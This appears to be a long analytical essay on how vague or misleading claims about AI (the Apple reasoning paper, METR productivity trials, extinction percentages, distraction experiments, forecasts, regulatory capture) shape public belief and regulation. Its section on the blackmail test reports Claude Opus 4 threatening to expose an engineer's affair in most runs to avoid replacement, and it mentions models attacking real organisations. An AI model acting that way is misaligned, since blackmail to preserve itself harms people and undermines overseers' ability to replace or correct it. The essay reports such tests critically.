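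"The Illusion of Thinking" reported that reasoning models solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles but almost always failed from about eight disks upward, even when given the solution method. Shojaee and colleagues called this a "complete accuracy collapse" and suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They also wrote that their puzzles "represent a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", a caveat that is easy to miss given the title. Simon Willison thought the title had attracted people who already considered language models "over-hyped junk".

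In *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (LLMs are the large language models behind chatbots), Marcus called the argument "undeniably powerful" and wrote that the chances of models like Claude reaching AGI seemed "truly remote". He acknowledged a weakness, that many people also fail with eight disks, but replied that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. He also gained from the paper, writing in his subtitle that critics of language models had turned his name into a verb.

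Within days, Lawsen (2025) raised two objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. First, at about ten tokens (word fragments) a move, a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000 tokens to write out, but the models were limited to 64,000. Second, some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is there. This can't be done with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding a solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program instead of a list of moves, the models did very well on 15 disks, though he ran few trials.

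Lawsen had written the paper partly with Claude and, The Decoder reports, meant it as a joke. It was full of errors, but many people shared it as a serious refutation, as Marcus pointed out in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Its objection that some of the puzzles were impossible was correct, however, and Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They argue that their main finding survives because the models went wrong around move 40 of the 255 that eight disks require, long before they reached their output limit.

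In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out length as the problem, they asked for only a few moves at a time, but the model still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. It did far better on river crossings than Apple's results suggested. It solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four, and struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few routes work.

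A "collapse" in a model's success rate on whole towers can also occur while its skill at each move stays the same. A model that gets every move right 99% of the time will complete 127 moves without a mistake 28% of the time, and 255 moves only 8% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, since one model broke down before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10.

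The tests are good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long sequences of mechanical steps, but they are weak evidence about reasoning in general, and even weaker evidence about whether later models would have the same problem.

### Nineteen per cent slower

METR ran a randomized trial of AI coding tools, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%.

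Critics who quote "AI makes programmers 19% slower" leave out two warnings from Becker and colleagues, who said the result did not mean that AI was useless in other settings or that future models would not help in this one.

METR (2026) then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI (margin of error: 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results "only very weak evidence" and the savings probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

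People have misread this follow-up in both directions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, states that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged". The likely cause is METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%", which ordinarily would mean a slowdown. METR gained nothing from this ambiguity, so it was not strategic. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects posts that made the opposite mistake and presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% boost. The blogger Philipp Dubach gives the fairest summary, that the slowdown is a valid finding for its setting but not a current verdict on experienced developers.

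### The critics' best defence

Critics still have good reason to keep the 2025 trial in mind. The programmers felt faster while working more slowly, and the models they used had impressive benchmark scores, so neither a test score nor a user's enthusiasm shows that a tool is useful at work.

Much of the evidence for large gains is still of the weaker kind. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent estimated that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Looking back, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, around the time METR's trial measured a slowdown in a different group. METR's own staff, who know about this gap between estimates and measurements, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

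Gains for one person can also create work for others. *Vibe Coding* cites data from Faros AI, a company that monitors software teams, on 22,000 programmers. In May 2026 the individual gains remained, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per programmer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster.

This defence supports a claim about value, such as "companies are not yet earning much from AI", but not the claim that the systems cannot do the tasks. Someone who starts with the second claim and retreats to the first when a model succeeds is making a motte-and-bailey argument.

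### A thousand times too much water

In *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had planned near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. In late 2025, after the blogger Andy Masley challenged the comparison, Hao acknowledged that a mix-up of units had inflated it by a factor of about 1,000.

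A planned data centre that needs as much water as a whole town would still be a serious matter in a dry region, so the true figure would have supported her argument. The error looks like an honest mistake, and it went unnoticed for months, perhaps because it fitted what many readers already believed, just as companies are slow to recheck a flattering score.

It is also often unclear what water figures measure. A data centre's total consumption includes water used for services such as email storage and search, so it can't be attributed to chatbots alone. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, note that protesters' posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and the water use of chatbots, all under the name "AI". They argue that critics who treat these as one thing strengthen the industry's picture of AI as a single, powerful agent. Their own paper is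 also loose in places. For example, they state that industry leaders actively cultivate alarm about AI, which is a claim about motive.

### Extinction as a percentage

People who expect a catastrophe often express the danger as a single number. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) complains that people in the industry put the chance at 10%, 20% or 30% and that journalists repeat these figures without asking for evidence.

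The lack of evidence is not the only trouble, because such a number means little until the speaker adds an event, a period and any conditions. Here is what "a 10% chance" could imply about the next ten years:

| What the speaker means by 10% | Chance of extinction within ten years |
|---|---|
| Extinction within ten years | 10% |
| Extinction within a century, equally likely each year | 1% |
| Extinction within ten years if someone builds superintelligence, which has an even chance of happening | 5% |
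| Extinction or a permanent loss of human power within ten years, with the loss of power twice as likely | About 3% |

Small changes in a question's wording can change estimates of AI risk. In a 2023 survey by the research project AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other researchers in the same survey estimated the chance of this outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. These answers are rough expressions of worry, and the second digit of a figure such as 16% is not meaningful.

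A bare "10%" can be strategically ambiguous, since adding "within ten years" would be easy and the more alarming reading gets more attention. But people often give the number because an interviewer asked for one, and it is more informative than "AI could kill us all", which is compatible with any probability above zero. Jones's main example is one of the clearer ones. He reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that AI would kill all humans in roughly the next ten years. This estimate specifies an event and a period, but not how Hubinger reached 10% rather than 2%.

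Opponents of these warnings sometimes leave out conditions that the speaker stated. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. The book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the claim conditional on someone building superintelligence, and it gives no date for that.

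### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test. The company placed the model in a fictional firm and let it read emails showing that the firm was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, where the replacement shared Claude's values, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

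Many people repeated the blackmail finding without describing the test. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could do little except blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. Anthropic explained this in the system card, and added that when Claude had more options it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to managers. The 84% blackmail rate therefore applies to one contrived situation, and the claim that "AI blackmails people 84% of the time when you try to switch it off" misrepresents it as a rate for ordinary use.

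Sceptics made the reverse error when they dismissed the result as a model following a script. The prompt included an instruction to consider the long-term consequences of Claude's actions for its goals, but nobody told Claude to blackmail anyone. A contrived test can show that a model is capable of an action, but not how often it would take that action in real use. The objection that such behaviour occurs only in artificial tests became much weaker in July 2026, when models attacked real organisations.

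### What "really" means

Critics can protect a claim from evidence by leaving its key word undefined. No result can refute "AI cannot really reason" if the critic can always answer that what the model did was not real reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues come close to this in the appendix where they answer their critics. They did not let the models write programs to solve the test puzzles because, they argue, someone can use tools without "genuine understanding", but they do not say how an observer would recognise it.

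But they also offer a more definite criterion, writing that a program counts as evidence when nobody knows the solution in advance and finding it takes reasoning. A model can meet this condition, and there is a strong case that models that settle open mathematical conjectures have met it.

El Louadi's standards are harder to satisfy. He wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed "sustained" self-improvement by an AI, without saying how long it would have to last. As evidence that progress was slowing, he wrote that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. He applies a looser standard to the harms he considers urgent. His table of risks lists "300M+ jobs at risk" as a current, observable impact, although it is a forecast.

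Jones, too, writes that there is no evidence of AI improving itself. Before his article appeared in October 2026, Anthropic had estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development. This is some evidence of AI improving itself, though not of it doing so unaided.

A critic can raise a standard without being evasive if they state in advance what result would change their mind. If a model has memorised a test, a harder test is the right response, and a critic who learns that an old test was too easy should say so. Marcus and Brundage stated their criteria in advance by drawing up ten tests for their bet, though most people could not pass some of them.

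### Can outsiders manufacture confusion?

Most of the critics' errors are not what historians call manufactured ignorance, because nobody hid the facts from the audience. Apple's prompts, METR's data and the MIT report's description of its sample were all public, so other people found the problems quickly, sometimes within days. Shojaee and colleagues withdrew the impossible puzzles, and Hao corrected her figure.

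There is also direct evidence that much of the dispute is honest. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On extinction, optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree on the current state of the technology but not on how fast it will advance or whether people could recover from a failure. Speakers left about 40% of the definitions they relied on unstated, which Koçak and colleagues take as a sign that the speakers thought them self-evident. A speaker can therefore leave a word undefined without any strategic motive. The study covers what guests said on one podcast, not what they privately thought.

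The case for the word "manufactured" depends on what critics do after a claim is corrected. A campaigner who knows the conditions attached to the 95% or the 19% and still quotes the figure without them is withholding available knowledge from an audience. This does not require private data, and the tobacco industry worked largely with published studies. Critics can also gain book sales, subscriptions, donations and influence over laws, and some have a great deal of money. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Apple competes in AI and was behind its rivals when its researchers published their paper, days before its annual developer conference. That gives the company a motive, although the researchers had been publishing similar criticisms for some time.

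Repeating a claim while knowing it is misleading can therefore count as manufacture, but showing this requires evidence of what the person knew, as it does for a company. This evidence is sometimes easier to find for critics, because they argue in public and often reply to their opponents by name. A critic's reply to a correction, for example, shows that they had seen it.

Critics usually have no private evidence, but former employees are the main exception. Jones complains that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction, gave little detail about how it would happen. Coxon may have only a general opinion, or he may know things he cannot legally disclose. Listeners are likely to assume the second because he worked there. He could tell them which it is without revealing any secret.

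## What unclear claims do to public beliefs

Listeners may assume that Coxon knows more about the danger than he can say, but nobody has measured how many do. Most of the cases so far also lack measurements of what listeners believed. The evidence about beliefs comes from experiments with prepared texts, opinion polls, and forecasts that were later scored.

### Changing the words and changing the message

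Critics of glosslighting expect words normally used for people to give readers an inflated idea of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 815 US residents in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. One group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while another read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Two other groups read about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest videos and products, one in humanlike language and the other in plain language.

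Hou and colleagues measured 13 opinions, such as whether AI will replace doctors and whether people might lose control of it. The evidence favoured little or no difference between humanlike and plain wording on 12 of them and was inconclusive on the other. A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, and afterwards had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The evidence on their fear of losing control was inconclusive.

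The message mattered more than the vocabulary, at least in one sitting. That weakens the case against humanlike words, but most of these readers had probably heard about "thinking" machines for years, and a few pages of plain prose would hardly undo the effect. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on phrases like "low risk" or "90% of the code", whose possible meanings differ much more.

People can change their beliefs about AI without changing their behavior. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* describes an experiment with 993 people, some of whom received information about how AI could erode children's skill with numbers. On average, those who received it went from believing that AI tools helped to believing that unrestricted use did harm in the long run. Their demand for the tools stayed the same, but their support for restricting them rose. These positions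 are compatible, since a parent may dislike a tool and still not want their child to be the only one without it.

### The distraction argument

A common complaint about extinction warnings is that they draw attention away from the harm AI does now. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the complaint out as a formal argument:

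1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI
   - technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing that companies should regulate themselves
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks
   - political leaders concentrate their legislation on possible future AI
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

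The conclusion is that it does distract from them. It follows logically, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect of extinction talk is happening, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the funding and the alarm. Technology executives are prominent, but they were already powerful, and executives in other industries usually play risks down. Companies also worry about present harms, which can hurt their brands. Google took its image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Among politicians, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks.

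They also doubt the second premise, because the amount of attention is not always fixed, and concern about one danger of a technology can spread to others. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but grant that there may be some distraction.

The philosophers' case against the first premise is mostly about causes. It is persuasive for investment but less so for the other effects, where it generalises from a few examples to whole governments and industries. All of the examples date from 2024 or earlier. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction, but readers can check the reasoning without trusting him.

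The word "distract" is ambiguous. It can mean that a person who reads about extinction worries less about biased software, or that editors, foundations and ministries spend less time and money on software bias. These claims need different evidence, and people who argue about distraction rarely say which one they mean.

### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about individual readers in three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style the same across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York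 Times*.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with the control group's. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

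| Experiment | What people rated about present harms | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| May, 3,000 in the US and UK | Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| May | Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| June, 4,800 in the US | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
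| June | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June | Their impact (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| June | Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though most are too small to distinguish from chance. The one decrease, in May, is the only sign of distraction, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment. All groups considered present harms more likely than a catastrophe. Still, Hoes and Gilardi's title is firmer than their findings, which they sum up as no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

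The ratings also let people express worry about every risk at once, whereas newspapers have limited space and foundations have limited budgets. As Freire and colleagues note, the experiments do not show what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Other researchers argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that web searches on AI ethics had grown or held steady and that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funding, but nobody knows how much funding they would have received without the extinction warnings.

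A single set of headlines also cannot show the effect of years of them. By February 2024, the control group had already lived through the warnings of 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of slightly more exposure to similar warnings.

Extinction warnings may also be less gripping than people who make the distraction argument suppose. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction mobilised people least in every demographic group, while jobs and children mobilised them most. The researchers want the public to demand regulation, so they had no reason to favour a theme that fails. In their June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. By then, the warnings had not made AI a leading public concern or pushed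 other concerns aside.

### When experts seem to disagree

The tobacco industry's staged debate aimed more specifically to make people think that scientists disagreed. Experiments on climate change show that this can work. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, asked 2,167 Americans to estimate what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The true figure is about 97%.

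Some of them then read a real petition, supposedly signed by over 31,000 American scientists, which denied that there was evidence of catastrophic warming. Fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science, and the names included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls. The petition lowered the average estimate from 72% to 63%. A chart showing the 97% figure raised it from 71% to 90%, but the average did not change among people who saw the chart and then the petition.

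News coverage can do this without fake signatures. For *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) wrote a mock article that gave climate scientists and dissenters equal space. Its readers estimated agreement among scientists at 63.5% on average, compared with 68.9% in a control group, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The article had no significant effect on readers' acceptance of climate change or support for climate policies, so a single article seems to change what people think scientists believe more readily than what they believe themselves.

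Cook and colleagues also explained to some participants beforehand how tobacco companies had staged a debate, and those participants' estimate was 70%, about the same as the control group's. But according to *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, six kinds of forewarning failed to strengthen people's belief in climate change.

These results apply to AI only where experts agree, and they disagree about the risk of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who disagreed sharply, and those who knew least about safety research were the least concerned. A television debate with one expert on each side therefore represents the field fairly, though viewers may want to know how familiar each speaker is with the safety work. Giving both sides equal time would mislead viewers on a settled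 question, such as whether an AI model has ever broken into a real organisation's systems.

Overstating agreement can mislead people too. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI. A booster or a campaigner who invented a consensus could probably benefit in the same way. Nobody seems to have tested how a staged disagreement between AI experts affects the public.

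### Crying wolf

Marcus described the Mythos release as "Scare, hype, release". If companies keep issuing warnings and no disaster follows, people may also stop believing the warnings, including one that turns out to be right. This "cry wolf" hypothesis is plausible, but it seems no one has tested it directly for AI. A good test would follow the same people through a warning and the uneventful months after it.

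How much trust a warning should lose when no catastrophe follows depends on the probability and timeframe it gave. Suppose one person forecasts a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years and another says there is no danger. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of three quiet years is 97% on the first view and 100% on the second, so three quiet years barely help listeners choose between them. If the first person had forecast a 90% chance within three years, the quiet would be ten times as likely on the sceptic's view, and listeners should trust the sceptic far more. "AI could kill us all" gives no probability or date, so no quiet period counts against it, and listeners have to decide for themselves when to stop paying attention.

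Opinion polls give some indirect evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60% in various polls, despite years of warnings. According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Americans' views of AI scientists did not become more favourable between 2024 and 2025, although they might have if the alarm had been a passing panic. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But by then models had attacked real organisations, so the poll does not show how people react to warnings when nothing happens.

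The same poll found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This fits the cry-wolf hypothesis, but people may also distrust these leaders because of concerns about jobs, children or money, and a single poll cannot show that trust fell. The fable also has only one boy giving the alarm, whereas warnings about AI come from several people, so someone who distrusts Altman can still believe Hinton.

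National averages could also hide a group that has stopped listening to claims about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Nobody knows how much of that gap comes from fatigue with such claims and how much from party loyalty.

### Which way the public errs

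Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys and found that more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively in each, although the size of the gap depended on the wording. In a Pew survey that offered a middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* report that most people think AI is developing too fast, and that Americans want to slow its development but not stop it.

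These polls cannot show whether people worry too much or too little, because nobody knows the true size of the risk. Beliefs about progress are easier to check. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

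| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, who expected more than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above the average forecast: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by METR's measure | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
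| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a different survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the median was 20 points too low. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that to about 75%.

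Still, Todd's results count against the simple view that hype has inflated public beliefs about AI, because the public did not expect too much. The heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Someone who believed them would have made better forecasts than someone who dismissed their claims as sales talk.

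Some forecasts may look too low because companies inflated their test scores by gaming benchmarks, if they did so. Inflated scores cannot explain the low forecasts for revenue or mathematics, though. Most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, so they underestimated the systems' abilities more than their effects.

Hype may still have raised beliefs from an even lower starting point. It may also have lowered them, if people who had seen one exaggerated demonstration discounted the next real advance. Todd's scores are consistent with either possibility, because nobody can compare them with scores from a public that never heard the claims.

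A particular claim can mislead people whatever the public's average error. Weil's announcement about the Erdős problems was wrong, even though later models did solve open problems. The difference between six months and 18 months also matters a great deal to a customer with a one-year contract.

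## What unclear claims do to regulation and safety norms

Legislators and officials hear the same claims about AI as everyone else, but when they misread one, their mistake can become a rule that other people have to follow. An unclear claim can lead them to wait, to base a law on a word nobody has clearly defined, or to act suddenly on something outsiders cannot check.

### Waiting for better evidence

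Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 partly for lack of evidence. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and asked a group of academics to advise him. Their June 2025 report used the tobacco industry as an example of what happens when companies withhold evidence. That September, Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

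Opponents of SB 1047 made some honest arguments as well as false ones, so manufactured doubt is a poor explanation for the year's delay. Unlike the tobacco companies, Newsom said what was missing, asked people to find it, and then signed a law.

Regulation can stall for reasons other than uncertainty about AI's risks. In September 2026, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* reported that the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence" in Washington. President Trump has mostly encouraged the companies to police themselves because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Better evidence about the risks might not change his mind, since his reason for waiting is the danger of losing that lead.

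*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that eleven weeks after Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown, there was no new law or real enforcement, only a voluntary accord the companies had signed at the White House. But Congress rarely passes anything in eleven weeks. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

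### Rules built on loose words

A law must state whom it covers, but words used in public debate, such as "frontier", "catastrophic" and "superintelligence", are vague. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier" model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU law but is not a frontier model under California's.

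Anyone with the training records can check how much computing a training run used. But that number measures the size of the run, while the public worries about what the model can do. As methods improve, a developer can get the same abilities from less computing, so a dangerous model may fall below a limit that once covered weaker ones.

SB 53 also limits "catastrophic risk" to harm from a single incident that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If criminals used a model for 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) similarly complain that people who use "safety" only for the risk of extinction imply that biased police software is not a safety matter for the people it affects. A voter who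 supports an "AI safety law" may have a different harm in mind from the one the law covers.

Nobody has found a comparable number for superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement described it as AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A model that settles famous conjectures but fails at a few children's puzzles might not be covered by a ban that used this definition. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to humans, which would require an agreed way to measure the difference.

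A single undefined word can make a proposed rule unclear. Amodei wants speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude already leads 26% of the company's research and development. Without a definition of "full", nobody can tell whether the limit would apply at 50%, at 90% or only when humans are no longer involved.

Even an exact definition is useless to the public if it is secret. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy) describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that directs national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking skills. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the government's framework. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to pass them and a criminal could learn from them. Secrecy is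 harder to justify for the framework itself, which the administration reportedly finished in August and declined to publish, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### The regulatory capture argument

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. VandeHei and Allen add that Amodei suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and letting the government block training or releases.

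David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He objected that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

"Regulatory capture" has more than one meaning. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit, so his concern was who controls the regulator. Sacks is talking about rules so expensive that they shut out small competitors. A law could do either without the other, so each claim needs its own evidence.

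As an explanation of why AI companies warn about AI, the argument has three steps:

1. Alarm about AI leads governments to adopt strict rules.
2. Strict rules favour established companies.
3. Established companies therefore raise the alarm.

Alarm about AI has been slow to produce strict rules. Prominent researchers and executives have warned of catastrophe since 2023, but by December 2026 Congress had passed no law to regulate the most advanced models. That could change, because Democrats who want to regulate AI won control of Congress in November. The harshest federal measure so far was the June order against Anthropic, the company best known for its warnings.

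Strict rules favour established companies if compliance costs every company the same amount. Suppose it costs $20 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with $30 billion, but half of it for a start-up with $40 million. Laws can exempt small firms, though. The heaviest duties under SB 53 apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so this start-up would be exempt from them.

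Sacks's point about small custom models therefore depends on what "frontier" means. A law limited to the most powerful models would not affect a firm that adapts a small one for its accounts department. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. If Congress extended the rules to those models, Sacks's charge would be much stronger.

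The waiting period is harder to judge. A leading company that has to wait gives its rivals time to catch up, but if the rivals have to wait too, their relative positions may hardly change. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked for a slower pace. A company trying to overtake Anthropic, and just large enough to be covered by the law, would have the best reason to complain.

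Even if established companies gain from AI regulation, it does not follow that they raise the alarm for that reason, because people can gain from a rule they support for other reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle's classic example is the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because it was good for business. AI company leaders' private warnings, some made before the companies existed, suggest that the leaders are at least partly motivated by sincere concern.

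There is some evidence that businesses sound more worried in public. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) studied 348 organisations and individuals who had both answered a European Commission survey about AI regulation and sent in written comments. A language model rated the concern in each comment on the survey's 0-to-5 scale. Business associations expressed more concern in their comments than in their survey answers, by an average of 1.0 point. For public authorities, the gap was smaller or reversed.

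This fits the capture argument but supports it only weakly. The model rated how prominent a concern was in the text, while survey respondents rated how strong it was. Across all respondents, the two ratings of concern about safety were almost unrelated (correlation of 0.03). Batzdorfer and Santagiustina also decline to treat the gap as a measure of strategic intent. The comments date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and a business association represents many firms that merely use AI.

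### What the companies asked for and opposed

A company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would probably ask for strict, expensive rules, a single federal standard that stops states from adding their own, and protection from lawsuits for anyone who complies. The evidence on whether companies have asked for these things is mixed.

| Position | Does it fit the capture argument? |
|---|---|
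| OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 | No. The bill aimed its costs at developers of very large models, and OpenAI fought it |
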